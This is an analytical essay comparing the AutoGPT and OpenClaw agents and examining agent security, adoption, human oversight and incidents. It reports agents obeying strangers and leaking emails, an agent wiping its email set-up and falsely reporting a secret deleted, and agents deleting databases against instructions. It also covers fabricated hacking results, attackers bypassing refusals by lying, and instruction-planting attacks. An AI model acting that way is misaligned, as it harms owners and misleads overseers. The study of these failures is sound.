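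## AutoGPT and OpenClaw: two open-source agents that spread in weeks

AutoGPT, released in March 2023, and OpenClaw, released in November 2025, allow a rough comparison between an old model and a recent one in similar tools. Both are open-source agents that run a general-purpose model in a loop on the user's own computer, and both became famous within weeks. AutoGPT finished very few of the jobs people gave it, but OpenClaw, whose models were almost three years newer, worked well enough that people connected it to their email.

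### AutoGPT's loop and its failures

Toran Bruce Richards, who ran a small video game company, released AutoGPT about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The user gave the agent a name, a role and up to five goals. The program then ran essentially the same loop as Codex, using commands such as searching the web or saving a file. The project's description, preserved in PyPI's *Auto-GPT*, refers to this as chaining together the model's "thoughts".

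On 21 April 2023, three weeks after its release, AutoGPT passed 100,000 stars on GitHub, where a star is a public bookmark. *Agents on the Brain*, an essay published that spring by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, reports the milestone and explains why the agents disappointed people. GPT-4 could divide a job into sensible steps but often couldn't carry them out. It repeated the same step over and over, or made up a result and got stuck, because it got little outside feedback. Each run also started from scratch, so the agent didn't learn from previous attempts.

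AutoGPT was also expensive to run. GPT-4 cost about 3 cents per thousand tokens of input, so a prompt of 8,000 tokens cost about 24 cents. Fifty steps with prompts that long would have cost about $12, whether or not the agent made progress.

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) found that AutoGPT did badly on its questions for AI assistants, which Starace later used to compare scaffolds. One co-author worked at AutoGPT, so the test was unlikely to be biased against it. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly at each level of difficulty.

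| | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 2 | Level 3 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1 | 2.6 | 0 |
| GPT-4 in AutoGPT | 14.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| GPT-4 with tools chosen by a person | 30.3 | 9.7 | 0 |
| People | 93.9 | 91.8 | 87.3 |

When the levels are weighted by their number of questions, AutoGPT scored about 5 per cent overall and GPT-4 alone about 4 per cent. AutoGPT took nearly eight minutes over an easy question that GPT-4 alone answered in 11 seconds. In the third row, where a person picked suitable tools for each question, the same model scored about 15 per cent, three times as much as in AutoGPT. GPT-4 therefore had ability that AutoGPT had not drawn out, as *The Agency Overhang* had argued that spring. Even then, GPT-4 failed at about 85 per cent of questions that most people could answer.

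In *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, Yang, Yue and He (2023) tested AutoGPT-style agents on simulated shopping and household tasks. The agents did significantly better when they could consult a second program, separate from GPT-4, that had learned from examples.

Little harm followed. ChaosGPT, the agent meant to destroy humanity, reportedly looked up nuclear weapons and posted rude tweets about people. When a journalist asked AutoGPT for a public figure's email address, it couldn't find the right one. Zvi Mowshowitz's relaxed reaction, described earlier, was reasonable for an agent this weak.

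### How OpenClaw differs

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, had spent 13 years building a PDF software company. He said the first prototype of OpenClaw took him an hour (Roytburg, 2026, *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?*). He published it in November 2025 as Warelay, short for WhatsApp Relay, and by January it was called Clawdbot. Anthropic complained that the name infringed its trademark, so Steinberger changed it to Moltbot on 27 January 2026. Three days later he changed it to OpenClaw because he didn't like how Moltbot sounded. The tool's popularity surged during those days, around the time of a post on the programmers' forum Hacker News that *Agents Unleashed* mentions.

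Users talk to OpenClaw through an ordinary chat app. Its central program, the gateway, runs on the user's computer and connects a model to WhatsApp, Telegram, Discord or iMessage, according to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026). The agent can run commands on that computer and operate a web browser. Users choose the model, which can be commercial, such as Claude, or open-weight, such as DeepSeek.

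OpenClaw also keeps a memory between conversations. It stores the agent's personality, instructions, facts about the user and a long-term memory in text files, and inserts the main ones into every prompt. The agent can edit all of these files, including its own instructions. Every 30 minutes the gateway prompts the model to go through a checklist, so the agent can answer an email or run a program without waiting for a message from the user. Users can add "skills", which are folders of instructions for particular jobs, and share them through a public registry called ClawHub.

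AutoGPT could already browse the web and save files, but nothing stayed active after a run ended. The bigger change with OpenClaw is that an agent stays on for months, remembers things and reads messages from anyone who can reach its inbox. This makes it more useful to its owner but also gives strangers many more chances to interfere with it.

In mid-February, as Willison reported, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and would hand the project to an independent foundation.

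### What the star counts show

OpenClaw had 247,000 GitHub stars on 2 March 2026. By 26 March, it had 337,000 and ClawHub offered more than 37,200 skills, according to *OpenClaw Ecosystem Security Report* by Chen, Liao and colleagues. Binns (2026), writing for an Australian research centre, noted how remarkably fast people were adopting OpenClaw, which had begun as one developer's weekend project.

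But AutoGPT's stars had grown about as fast. It gained more than 4,500 a day over its first three weeks, while OpenClaw gained about 3,750 a day in March. These periods fall at different points in each tool's rise, and OpenClaw probably grew faster on its busiest days in January. Still, AutoGPT attracted huge interest with a model that failed at nearly everything, so that level of interest is little evidence that an agent works.

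Starring a project on GitHub takes one click and doesn't show that the person installed it, and people can add stars with fake accounts. Stars also remain after people lose interest. Trendshift's *Significant-Gravitas/AutoGPT* shows that AutoGPT had 188,200 stars in late November 2026 but had gained only 826 of them in the previous two months. Security companies' internet scans are better evidence of OpenClaw's spread because they count running copies.

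### Exposed installations, malicious skills and slow updates

Steinberger designed OpenClaw to run privately on its owner's machine. Many people instead put it on rented servers and left its control panel open to the internet. MITRE (2026), a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, reports that a researcher found hundreds of these panels on 25 January. The researcher could access credentials for connected apps and give the agents orders.

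On 31 January, Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted more than 21,000 exposed installations. Less than a week earlier, Censys had seen only about 1,000, according to the security company Adversa AI. Later counts were higher, but the companies counted different things. Securonix reports that Bitsight found more than 30,000 separate installations over 13 days, some of them online only briefly, and that SecurityScorecard found 40,214 and judged 63 per cent of those it observed to be vulnerable. Flare's *Widespread OpenClaw Exploitation by Multiple Threat Groups* gives a figure of over 312,000, but this includes every machine found accepting connections on the port OpenClaw normally uses, and some of those may be running other software. "Tens of thousands" is the safest summary for early February. These scans can't be used to work out the total number of users, because they miss every copy that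 its owner set up properly.

Installations clustered at the big cloud providers. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), SecurityScorecard took this as a sign that people were reusing the same insecure set-ups. If so, one insecure set-up could spread as easily as the tool.

Criminals were also quick to target OpenClaw users. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) describes more than 230 malicious skills researchers found on ClawHub and GitHub between 27 January and 1 February. The skills were disguised as useful tools, such as automated cryptocurrency traders, and tricked people into installing malware. Intelligibberish's *OpenClaw's Security Nightmare* (2026), a less reliable source, cites a Koi Security audit that classed 341 of 2,857 skills (about 12 per cent) as malicious. Adversa AI says anyone with a week-old GitHub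 account could publish a skill. Because this fraud deceives the person installing the skill, it would succeed however good the model was.

OpenClaw's own code also had serious flaws. Adversa AI describes one that let an attacker run commands on a user's machine after a single click, rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity. According to Intelligibberish, the developers released a fix on 30 January, before the flaw became public. That was fast for a volunteer project, but the fix protected only the people who installed it. SecurityScorecard, whose scans continued into February, still found 15,200 installations on which an attacker could run commands. Some of these may have been vulnerable because of other flaws, but the tool had clearly spread faster than its fixes.

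Researchers have since measured how much an agent's scaffold affects its security when the model stays the same. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) reports attempts to plant lasting false instructions in agents' files. With GPT-5.4 as the model, about 70 per cent succeeded in OpenClaw, compared with 10 per cent or less in two other agents. The model also mattered, since at least half of the attempts succeeded in one of those two agents when it used DeepSeek V4 Pro.

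### Moltbook

On 28 January 2026, while OpenClaw was spreading rapidly, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a forum where only AI agents were supposed to post. He directed an AI assistant to build it. Within days, journalists reported that its exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on the site. A cryptocurrency named after the forum rose more than 1,800 per cent in a day.

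Moltbook registered 2.6 million agents in its first weeks, but initially it couldn't check whether a poster was an agent, and a reporter got in by pretending to be one. In February the site added a test meant to keep people out. It is unknown how much of the early content people wrote, so the most startling posts are poor evidence of what agents do when left alone.

Even a post that an agent really wrote may have been a person's idea. In one experiment, the owner of an OpenClaw agent called Ash asked it to summarise the previous day and post about it. Ash published a long, proud account of how it had protected a secret, which reads as if the agent had decided on its own to tell the story.

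Some agents went further than their owners expected. Jack Luo, a computer science student, told his OpenClaw agent to explore its abilities and connect to sites for agents. He later found that it had made him a dating profile and was screening possible matches. Luo had given it a vague instruction and broad access, and it was competent enough to act on the instruction, whereas AutoGPT would probably have failed to complete the sign-up form.

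### Two tests of OpenClaw agents

Ash was one of six OpenClaw agents in an experiment reported in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026). Four of the agents used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own isolated machine, an email account and access to a chat server. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

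Ash's secret was a made-up password that a researcher who wasn't Ash's owner had emailed to it and then asked it to delete. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it proposed wiping its whole email set-up, and did so once she agreed. The owner had to reinstall everything. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still in the online mailbox.

The agents also followed instructions from strangers. A researcher who claimed to be in a hurry got one agent to send him a list of 124 emails, mostly unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine of them. Another agent refused to give out a US Social Security number from an email, but when someone asked for the whole email, it sent it with the number included. Both models carried out most requests from people who weren't their owners, so the problem wasn't limited to one weak model. The agents did refuse some requests, such as helping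 to forge an email.

Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can happen and didn't try to measure how often they do. They gave each agent unrestricted use of the machine it ran on, which made failures worse. But the experiment was safer than normal use in another respect, because an agent on someone's own laptop can by default reach every file and account there.

They also found that OpenClaw was still rough. Agents often got stuck during installation and needed a person to help, and scheduled tasks frequently failed to start. Even after a software update fixed some of the faults, the agents almost never used the half-hourly check to pursue a goal by themselves. People started most of what the agents did. Tens of thousands of people had put OpenClaw online in a week, so polished software can't be the reason it spread.

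The second test measured reliability. The OpenClaw Foundation, which now runs the project, announced the first results on 24 November 2026 in Koc's *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (2026). *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) then extended the study to 19 models in five scaffolds, including OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex. Its 100 everyday tasks were based on requests people had sent to personal assistants, such as checking a bill or choosing a restaurant. Each task came with a realistic clutter of files, some out of date. An agent passed a task only if it met every requirement for correctness and safety.

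The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 62.5 per cent of its attempts. When it tried each task three times, it passed all three attempts on 48.8 per cent of tasks and at least one on 75.1 per cent. It therefore failed every time on about a quarter of the tasks and had mixed results on about another quarter. Mixed results are a problem for users because an agent may fail a task it has completed before.

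The grading was strict. In the restaurant task, 828 of 846 attempts chose the right place, but only 220 passed, mostly because the others didn't name the files that supported the choice. Many users wouldn't care about that, but they might care more about the safety results. Of the attempts that met every correctness requirement, 11 per cent broke a safety requirement, such as keeping private information out of a reply. Someone who checked only whether the job was done would miss these violations, though the study doesn't rate how serious each one was.

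In ShellBench, the choice of model generally affected success rates more than the choice of scaffold. Rates typically differed by 48 percentage points between the best and worst models in a given scaffold, but by only 8 points between scaffolds for a given model. In OpenClaw, scores ranged from 20 per cent with GLM-5.3 Flash to 63 per cent with GPT-6.1 Sol. Among the five best models, however, the gap was 8 points between models and 10 between scaffolds.

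One of the other scaffolds was Pi, the small agent program that OpenClaw was using as its core in February. By itself, Pi averaged 44.7 per cent across 18 models, slightly above OpenClaw's 43.0. People probably weren't drawn to OpenClaw because its extra layers made the model better at its work. The result is unfavourable to OpenClaw even though several of the researchers maintain it and have a reason to flatter it.

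### How companies and governments reacted

In February 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw's security risk to a virus. By May, Microsoft was testing its own product based on OpenClaw. In March, Chinese authorities restricted the use of OpenClaw at government agencies, state-owned companies and banks, while several local governments announced plans to build an industry around it. The Chinese technology companies Tencent and Z.ai launched services that used it. The US standards agency NIST announced work on standards for agents in February, with identity, authorisation and security as priorities.

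Large companies now offer the same kind of assistant to people who would never install OpenClaw. Koc and colleagues cite Meta's report that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up its Muse assistant within six weeks of launch, many of them connecting their email and calendars.

OpenClaw also became easier to use in August 2026, when version 2.0 simplified installation. But the new version didn't turn on the sandbox for untrusted code automatically, and it stored passwords unencrypted. Early in the year, one of the project's maintainers had warned that anyone who couldn't use a command line shouldn't run OpenClaw, and version 2.0 makes it easier for those people to run it. The large counts of exposed installations date from January and February, before this release, so they don't show whether users have become more careful.

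### Why did one matter and the other not?

The simplest explanation is that models got better. GPT-4 scored at most 15 per cent on GAIA in 2023, even with a person choosing its tools. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the newer GPT-4.1 scored about 50 per cent on GAIA's public questions in each of two scaffolds. ShellBench found that changing the model inside OpenClaw could triple its success rate. These results support the newsletter article that attributed OpenClaw's rise to Claude Opus 4.5 crossing a threshold.

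A better model doesn't explain the timing of the surge, however. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in the same month that Steinberger first published his project, but the surge came about two months later. Exposed installations then grew about twentyfold in under a week. The model made OpenClaw worth installing, but publicity and easy copying seem to have determined when people installed it and how many did so at once.

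Other changes between 2023 and 2026 could account for part of the difference. OpenClaw's design may have mattered in ways that benchmarks don't measure, since sending OpenClaw a text message is much easier than setting up AutoGPT's Python program and writing five goals. Agents also became cheaper to run. Koc and colleagues estimate that GPT-6.1 Sol cost 19 cents per attempt, less than a single long prompt to GPT-4 cost in 2023. And by 2026 many people had used programming agents for a year or more and were used to letting software act for them. For any of these reasons, AutoGPT might have struggled to find users in 2023 even with the same model.

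Publicity alone is a weaker explanation for OpenClaw's success. AutoGPT also got plenty of publicity, but interest faded once people found that it didn't work. Developers have continued to work on OpenClaw for ten months, and large companies have imitated it. This suggests that some people found it useful, but doesn't show how many still run it.

OpenClaw's security problems came mainly from the tool and its users. Owners left control panels open, ClawHub accepted skills from almost anyone, and OpenClaw was much easier to attack than some other agents running the same model. A rule about training new models would have changed none of this. The model did contribute indirectly, because people connected their email and passwords to an agent that could do something with them, and those accounts made an exposed installation worth attacking. An equally careless installation of AutoGPT would have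 given a thief much less to steal.

Swapping the models would help settle the question, as it would for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Code. Researchers could use the ShellBench tasks to test a current model in AutoGPT's 2023 code and GPT-4 in today's OpenClaw. If GPT-4 did well, people in 2023 were much closer to a useful and dangerous agent than they realised.

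## How fast agents are built, adopted and given authority

Within a few weeks, people installed OpenClaw, connected it to their accounts and wrote add-ons for it. Elsewhere, building agents' tools, adopting them and giving them authority happen at different speeds. One programmer directing a group of agents can now produce a very large program in days, while a company may need most of a year to change how its staff work. Users tend to give an agent more freedom gradually, as they get used to it. These differences matter because a program built quickly does little harm if nobody uses it, and even when few people have adopted agents, those who have can be at risk if they stop checking what the agents do.

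### Building

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and Claude Code depends on it. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes having Claude translate all 535,496 lines of Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025. The job would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and he thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. His estimate may be optimistic, because a rewrite planned for nine months can take over two years when colleagues keep adding features to the old version (The Pragmatic Engineer, *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*).

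Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude writing a translation guide, then tried it on three of the 1,448 files. After that, up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated a file, at least two others looked for mistakes in the translation, and a round of fixes followed. The copies shared folders and at first disrupted each other's unfinished work, so Sumner had the instructions changed to forbid the commands responsible. Bun's existing tests, which make over a million checks, could also run on the new version. Once every test passed, Sumner made the new code the main version. It contained 19 known faults that the old version didn't have, which the team has since fixed.

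The old program and its tests gave the agents an unusually clear target. Building new software takes longer. An OpenAI article, also called *Harness Engineering*, describes three engineers who used Codex to write about a million lines of code for a new project in five months.

GitHub's rewrite was slower and more cautious than Bun's. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) describes moving the software that runs GitHub's Copilot agent to 800,000 lines of Rust, which he says wasn't affordable before agents. The work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, or proposed code changes, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). People reviewed the changes, and GitHub kept releasing new versions throughout. But the average pull request would have been over 6,000 lines, which is a lot to read closely.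 In *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, Jovanović (2026) notes that headlines credited one engineer and $120,000 in tokens, although that engineer had a team's support. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that Shopify, X and Discord have also announced or finished large rewrites.

Translating a program mostly preserves what it does, so neither project made an agent much more capable. A new product can change more than a translation does. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic built Cowork, its agent for people who don't program, in about a week and a half, largely with Claude Code. A company can therefore release an existing kind of agent to a new group of users in less time than most safety reviews would take. The Bun project is weaker evidence about what older models can do, because Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. He also relied on a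 Claude Code feature for running many agents together, and says he would have had to write his own scaffold without it.

Even Bun's code took time to reach users after it was written. Sumner merged it on 14 May, and Claude Code began using it on 17 June. On 19 July, Willison found it running on what appeared to be millions of devices, but Bun's developers had still released it to their other users only as a test version.

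### More code, less extra software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the extra code turns into finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. With autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents combined, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 180 per cent more commits (saved sets of changes), but worked on only 50 per cent more projects and published only 30 per cent more releases.

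Demirer and colleagues explain the drop with a model in which every stage needs both the output of the stage before and some human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for a person's time. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights (an invented choice) shows how strong this limit is. If *A* is the amount of code and *H* is human effort, and both equal 1 before AI, then

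output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

The −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) / 0.25. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21 per cent. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26 per cent, because people still have to decide what to build, review it and release it.

More new apps came out in three of four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the apps were poor or people hadn't found them. They studied mostly public projects, so they could have missed useful tools that companies built for themselves.

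These results fit the slow-adoption argument. Human review slows releases, partly because reviewers find mistakes, but a company in a hurry can review less, and somebody writing malware may have no reviewers to wait for.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company that reduced the share of code changes that people reviewed. In June 2025 its technology chief told engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 before the order to 44.3 ten months after it. AI caused only part of this increase, and the paper's main estimate is that it multiplied a developer's output by 1.46.

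A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI, and most of the remaining gain came with further use. Three important Claude models came out during the study, but the gap in output between AI users and other developers didn't widen after any of them. This suggests that practice with existing tools mattered more than each new model. However, few developers were still working without AI by then, so the comparison could easily have missed an effect.

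The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Reviewers also commented less often. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 per cent, while about half still got only an approval with no comment. These figures imply that people reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but that the number no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

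Developers didn't undo or fix merged changes any more often than before. That is reassuring about obvious bugs, but a security flaw can go unnoticed for years, and people who read less code will probably notice fewer flaws. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found a similar change in leading open-source AI projects, where output grew while human review comments per line of code fell. Code from automated accounts received far fewer comments than other code.

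### Adoption

Programmers have taken up agents quickly. *Agentic Much?* (2026) dates the first programming assistant with agent-like abilities to 2024 and says nearly every major AI provider had its own by spring 2025. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that the share of GitHub projects showing signs of programming agents more than doubled between late 2025 and June 2026. At the company He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months. The company paid for AI tools with no token limit and encouraged people to experiment, so most others probably adopted agents more slowly.

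Agents are much less common outside software engineering, which accounted for nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's February 2026 data. No other field accounted for more than a few per cent.

To measure the usage gap among people who pay for ChatGPT, OpenAI counted reasoning tokens, the text a model generates while working out an answer. Among subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, a $20-a-month plan, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median user. Heavy users used almost three times as many per message, so they also seem to have sent more than twice as many messages. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as many reasoning tokens as the typical subscriber.

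Nearly every product has heavy and light users, so a sevenfold difference in use doesn't show that the typical subscriber is missing out. Asking for a recipe takes fewer reasoning tokens than checking a proof. OpenAI also left out its most expensive subscription and the programmers who connect to its models directly, which probably understates the gap.

OpenAI's figures for businesses are better evidence of unused tools. Among people who used ChatGPT Enterprise at least once a month, 19 per cent had never tried data analysis, 14 per cent had never tried the reasoning feature and 12 per cent had never tried search. Their employers had already paid for access, so cost wasn't the obstacle. But 81 per cent had tried data analysis at least once, though that doesn't show how many came to rely on it.

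All these figures come from AI companies' own customers, public code or one employer enthusiastic about AI. They describe how people behave once they have access to AI tools, but they can't show what share of businesses use agents.

### Authority

Anthropic's February study measured how much freedom people give agents after adopting them. For Claude Code, the researchers could time each turn, from the moment Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. They also examined 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. These actions cover many more kinds of work, but Anthropic can't reliably tell which ones belong to the same job, so the researchers analyzed each one separately.

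The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

The rise was smooth, with no jump when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, so the company inferred a deployment overhang. It thinks experienced users were learning to trust Claude and giving it bigger jobs, while Anthropic's engineers kept improving Claude Code. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December, while the average number of times a person stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

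A smooth rise in turn length is fairly weak evidence of a deployment overhang. He and colleagues point out that users take months to switch to each new model, so use could change gradually even if ability improved suddenly. Improvements to Claude Code could also have made the agent more capable, in which case longer turns wouldn't mean that people were using autonomy the model could have handled all along. Anthropic's internal results have the same problem, because the models improved between August and December.

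The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic offers two possible reasons. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, which brought in many different kinds of work, and people may have returned from holiday hobby projects to more limited tasks at work. Neither would mean that users trusted Claude less. But if a change in users and tasks can shorten the longest turns, it could also have lengthened them in the autumn.

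Anthropic also compared its data with METR's estimate that Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The 99.9th-percentile turn in this comparison lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic takes the gap as a sign that people give models less freedom than they can handle, though it accepts that the two figures aren't directly comparable. METR's figure is the time a human needs, while Anthropic's is the time Claude spends working. If Claude finished a five-hour job in 20 minutes, Anthropic would record a 20-minute turn, even though the user had handed over the whole job. METR's agents also work without human help and can't do real damage. A user may have good reason not to leave an agent alone with a job it fails half the time.

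### Do experienced users still pay attention?

Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer steps in advance than new users but interrupt it nearly twice as often. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some of them may approve fewer steps because they have found the setting they prefer. Anthropic sees a change in how they supervise, from approving every action to watching and stepping in. The Decoder was more skeptical, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

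Interruptions are a poor measure of supervision, because a user who interrupts to change the request may not have been checking for dangerous actions. In Anthropic's sample, 32 per cent of interruptions happened because the user wanted to correct Claude or give it missing technical information, and 17 per cent because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users interrupted because they already had what they needed.

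Claude also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. This can prevent mistakes even when the user isn't paying attention, but only if Claude recognises that something is wrong.

A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of actions by agents that other companies had built. The share fell from 87 per cent on the simplest tasks to 67 per cent on complex ones. Claude classified each action from the surrounding text. Anthropic's checks found that it sometimes identified a human where there was none but almost never missed one, so the true share is probably below 73 per cent. However, people may have reviewed some of the agents' work later without Anthropic knowing. Many of the riskiest actions seemed to be tests with nothing real at stake.

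Anthropic's June report covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. Each instruction led to about 10 actions on average and sometimes more than 100. The share of sessions spent running software, such as installing it or changing its settings, grew from 14 to 21 per cent. Such work can be riskier than writing code, because a mistake may affect a system that people are already using. The report excludes sessions that run without a user present, which make up a substantial share of activity and are where supervision matters most.

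AI companies have given agents more authority than most of their customers have given them. Bodkin and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, meaning that Claude did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, wrote that Anthropic was at a stage where people step in only when something unusual happens, and was moving towards one where Claude starts most of the agents itself.

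### Which uses are fast and which are slow

Agents spread fastest where software can check their work and one person can decide to use them. A programmer can run tests overnight on a program that an agent has translated into another programming language, and someone with a personal assistant can connect it to their email without asking anyone. A criminal who uses an agent to break into a computer can also easily check whether the attempt worked.

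Old systems are slower to change, even in programming. At the company He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44 per cent in projects created since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, an increase that could have been due to chance. Anthropic's *How to prepare for AI-driven code modernization projects* says agents can finish modernising old code in months, but that the pace still depends on an organisation's ability to manage the change. In law, medicine and finance, checking an agent's answer may take as much expertise as producing it. Anthropic expects this could slow the growth of trust in agents, although a hurried employee could also skip the check.

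### How to tell whether authority is outrunning oversight

An agent can have more authority without becoming less safe if people also get better at spotting trouble, so auto-approval rates and turn lengths can't settle whether agents are becoming less safe. A more useful measure would be the share of irreversible actions that nobody had a chance to stop. A hypothetical rise in that share from 10 to 30 per cent in a year would mean people were giving up control over the actions that matter most. Anthropic's sample contained about 8,000 actions that appeared irreversible (the 0.8 per cent mentioned earlier) and about 270,000 with no apparent human involvement. Based on those totals alone, the number of actions in both groups could be anywhere from zero to 8,000.

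It would also help to know whether the people nominally in charge can catch a serious mistake. Bodkin and colleagues discuss a proposal by Chan and colleagues to test this by having an AI system deliberately sabotage research and seeing whether the company's oversight catches it. They think this mainly tests automated monitoring, so they also propose comprehension audits. An independent auditor would choose a recent piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If nobody on the team understood an important part, work that depended on it would stop until somebody did.

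Companies could repeat both tests every few months, using faults of similar difficulty. If people caught fewer faults while agents took more irreversible actions on their own, agents would be gaining authority faster than people could oversee them. The same tests would also have shown whether developers at He and colleagues' company undid so few changes because the code was good or because nobody had noticed its faults.

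## What harm deployed agents have done, and whether new models caused it

Until companies run tests like these, the best evidence of how oversight fails comes from incidents in which agents did damage. The relevant facts about each incident are how old the model was, what the scaffold, permissions or number of agents added, how much harm followed, and whether a test before release would have caught the problem. Harm from a model that had been on sale for months would support the argument that existing models are dangerous enough to create large risks, while harm that came only with a new model would support the view that the model's capability limits how much harm agents can do.

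### The espionage campaign run with Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group was using Claude Code to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had about 30 targets, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that "a handful" of the intrusions succeeded. In the ten days after it noticed the campaign, it banned the accounts it found and warned the organisations affected.

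Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, such as looking for weaknesses and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then reviewed the results for two to ten minutes. These figures measure effort, so they may understate how much the human decisions mattered to the operation.

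TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that other security experts were sceptical. Some thought Anthropic had exaggerated how independently Claude worked and played down what people did, and some suspected a marketing tactic. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* describes a similar split. Anthropic does benefit if people think its model is powerful and its security team is alert. But it also reported that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check everything.

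Anthropic doesn't say which version of Claude the group used, but it must have been one already available to customers in Claude Code. The group added its own framework, which ran many copies of Claude and connected them to security tools, most of them open source. Anthropic found little new hacking technology in the framework and thinks its strength came from combining ordinary tools. This is a real example of what Goemans and colleagues call systems gain. Nobody has published a comparison with what the group could do using Claude Code alone, so the example doesn't show how large the gain was.

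A test before release could have measured Claude's hacking ability and checked whether it would refuse to help with an attack. But the operators got around its refusals by lying about who they were, and testers can't try every lie or build every framework that a well-funded group might. Anthropic eventually caught the campaign by monitoring how customers used the model, which wouldn't have worked with an open-weight model.

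The extra harm from AI agents is hard to estimate. A few successful intrusions into companies and government agencies are serious, but state-sponsored hackers were breaking into them long before agents existed. Anthropic's account supports the claim that the group could attack more targets with fewer people, but it doesn't show that the victims would otherwise have been safe.

### Everyday accidents

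On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the main database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was running in Cursor, a programming tool, and used Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports that PocketOS's customers temporarily lost their records and bookings.

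The harm was smaller than it first looked. PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, restored the data from separate backups in about an hour that weekend and fixed the weakness that had allowed the deletion, according to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses*. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage.

The model contributed by guessing. When it ran into a problem with a password or access key, it deleted the database to "fix" the problem, despite written instructions not to do such things. A more careful model would have asked first, but limiting the agent's permissions would have prevented the deletion even with a careless model. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed an industry that connects agents to important systems faster than it builds protections. He isn't neutral, since his company chose the tool, but Railway's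 quick fix suggests that better protection was available.

In September, a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologised, according to ClawBeat's *'I broke something'* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a TechRadar article. The summary doesn't give the model's version or explain why the agent deleted the files, so we can't tell from it whether a newer model would have avoided the mistake.

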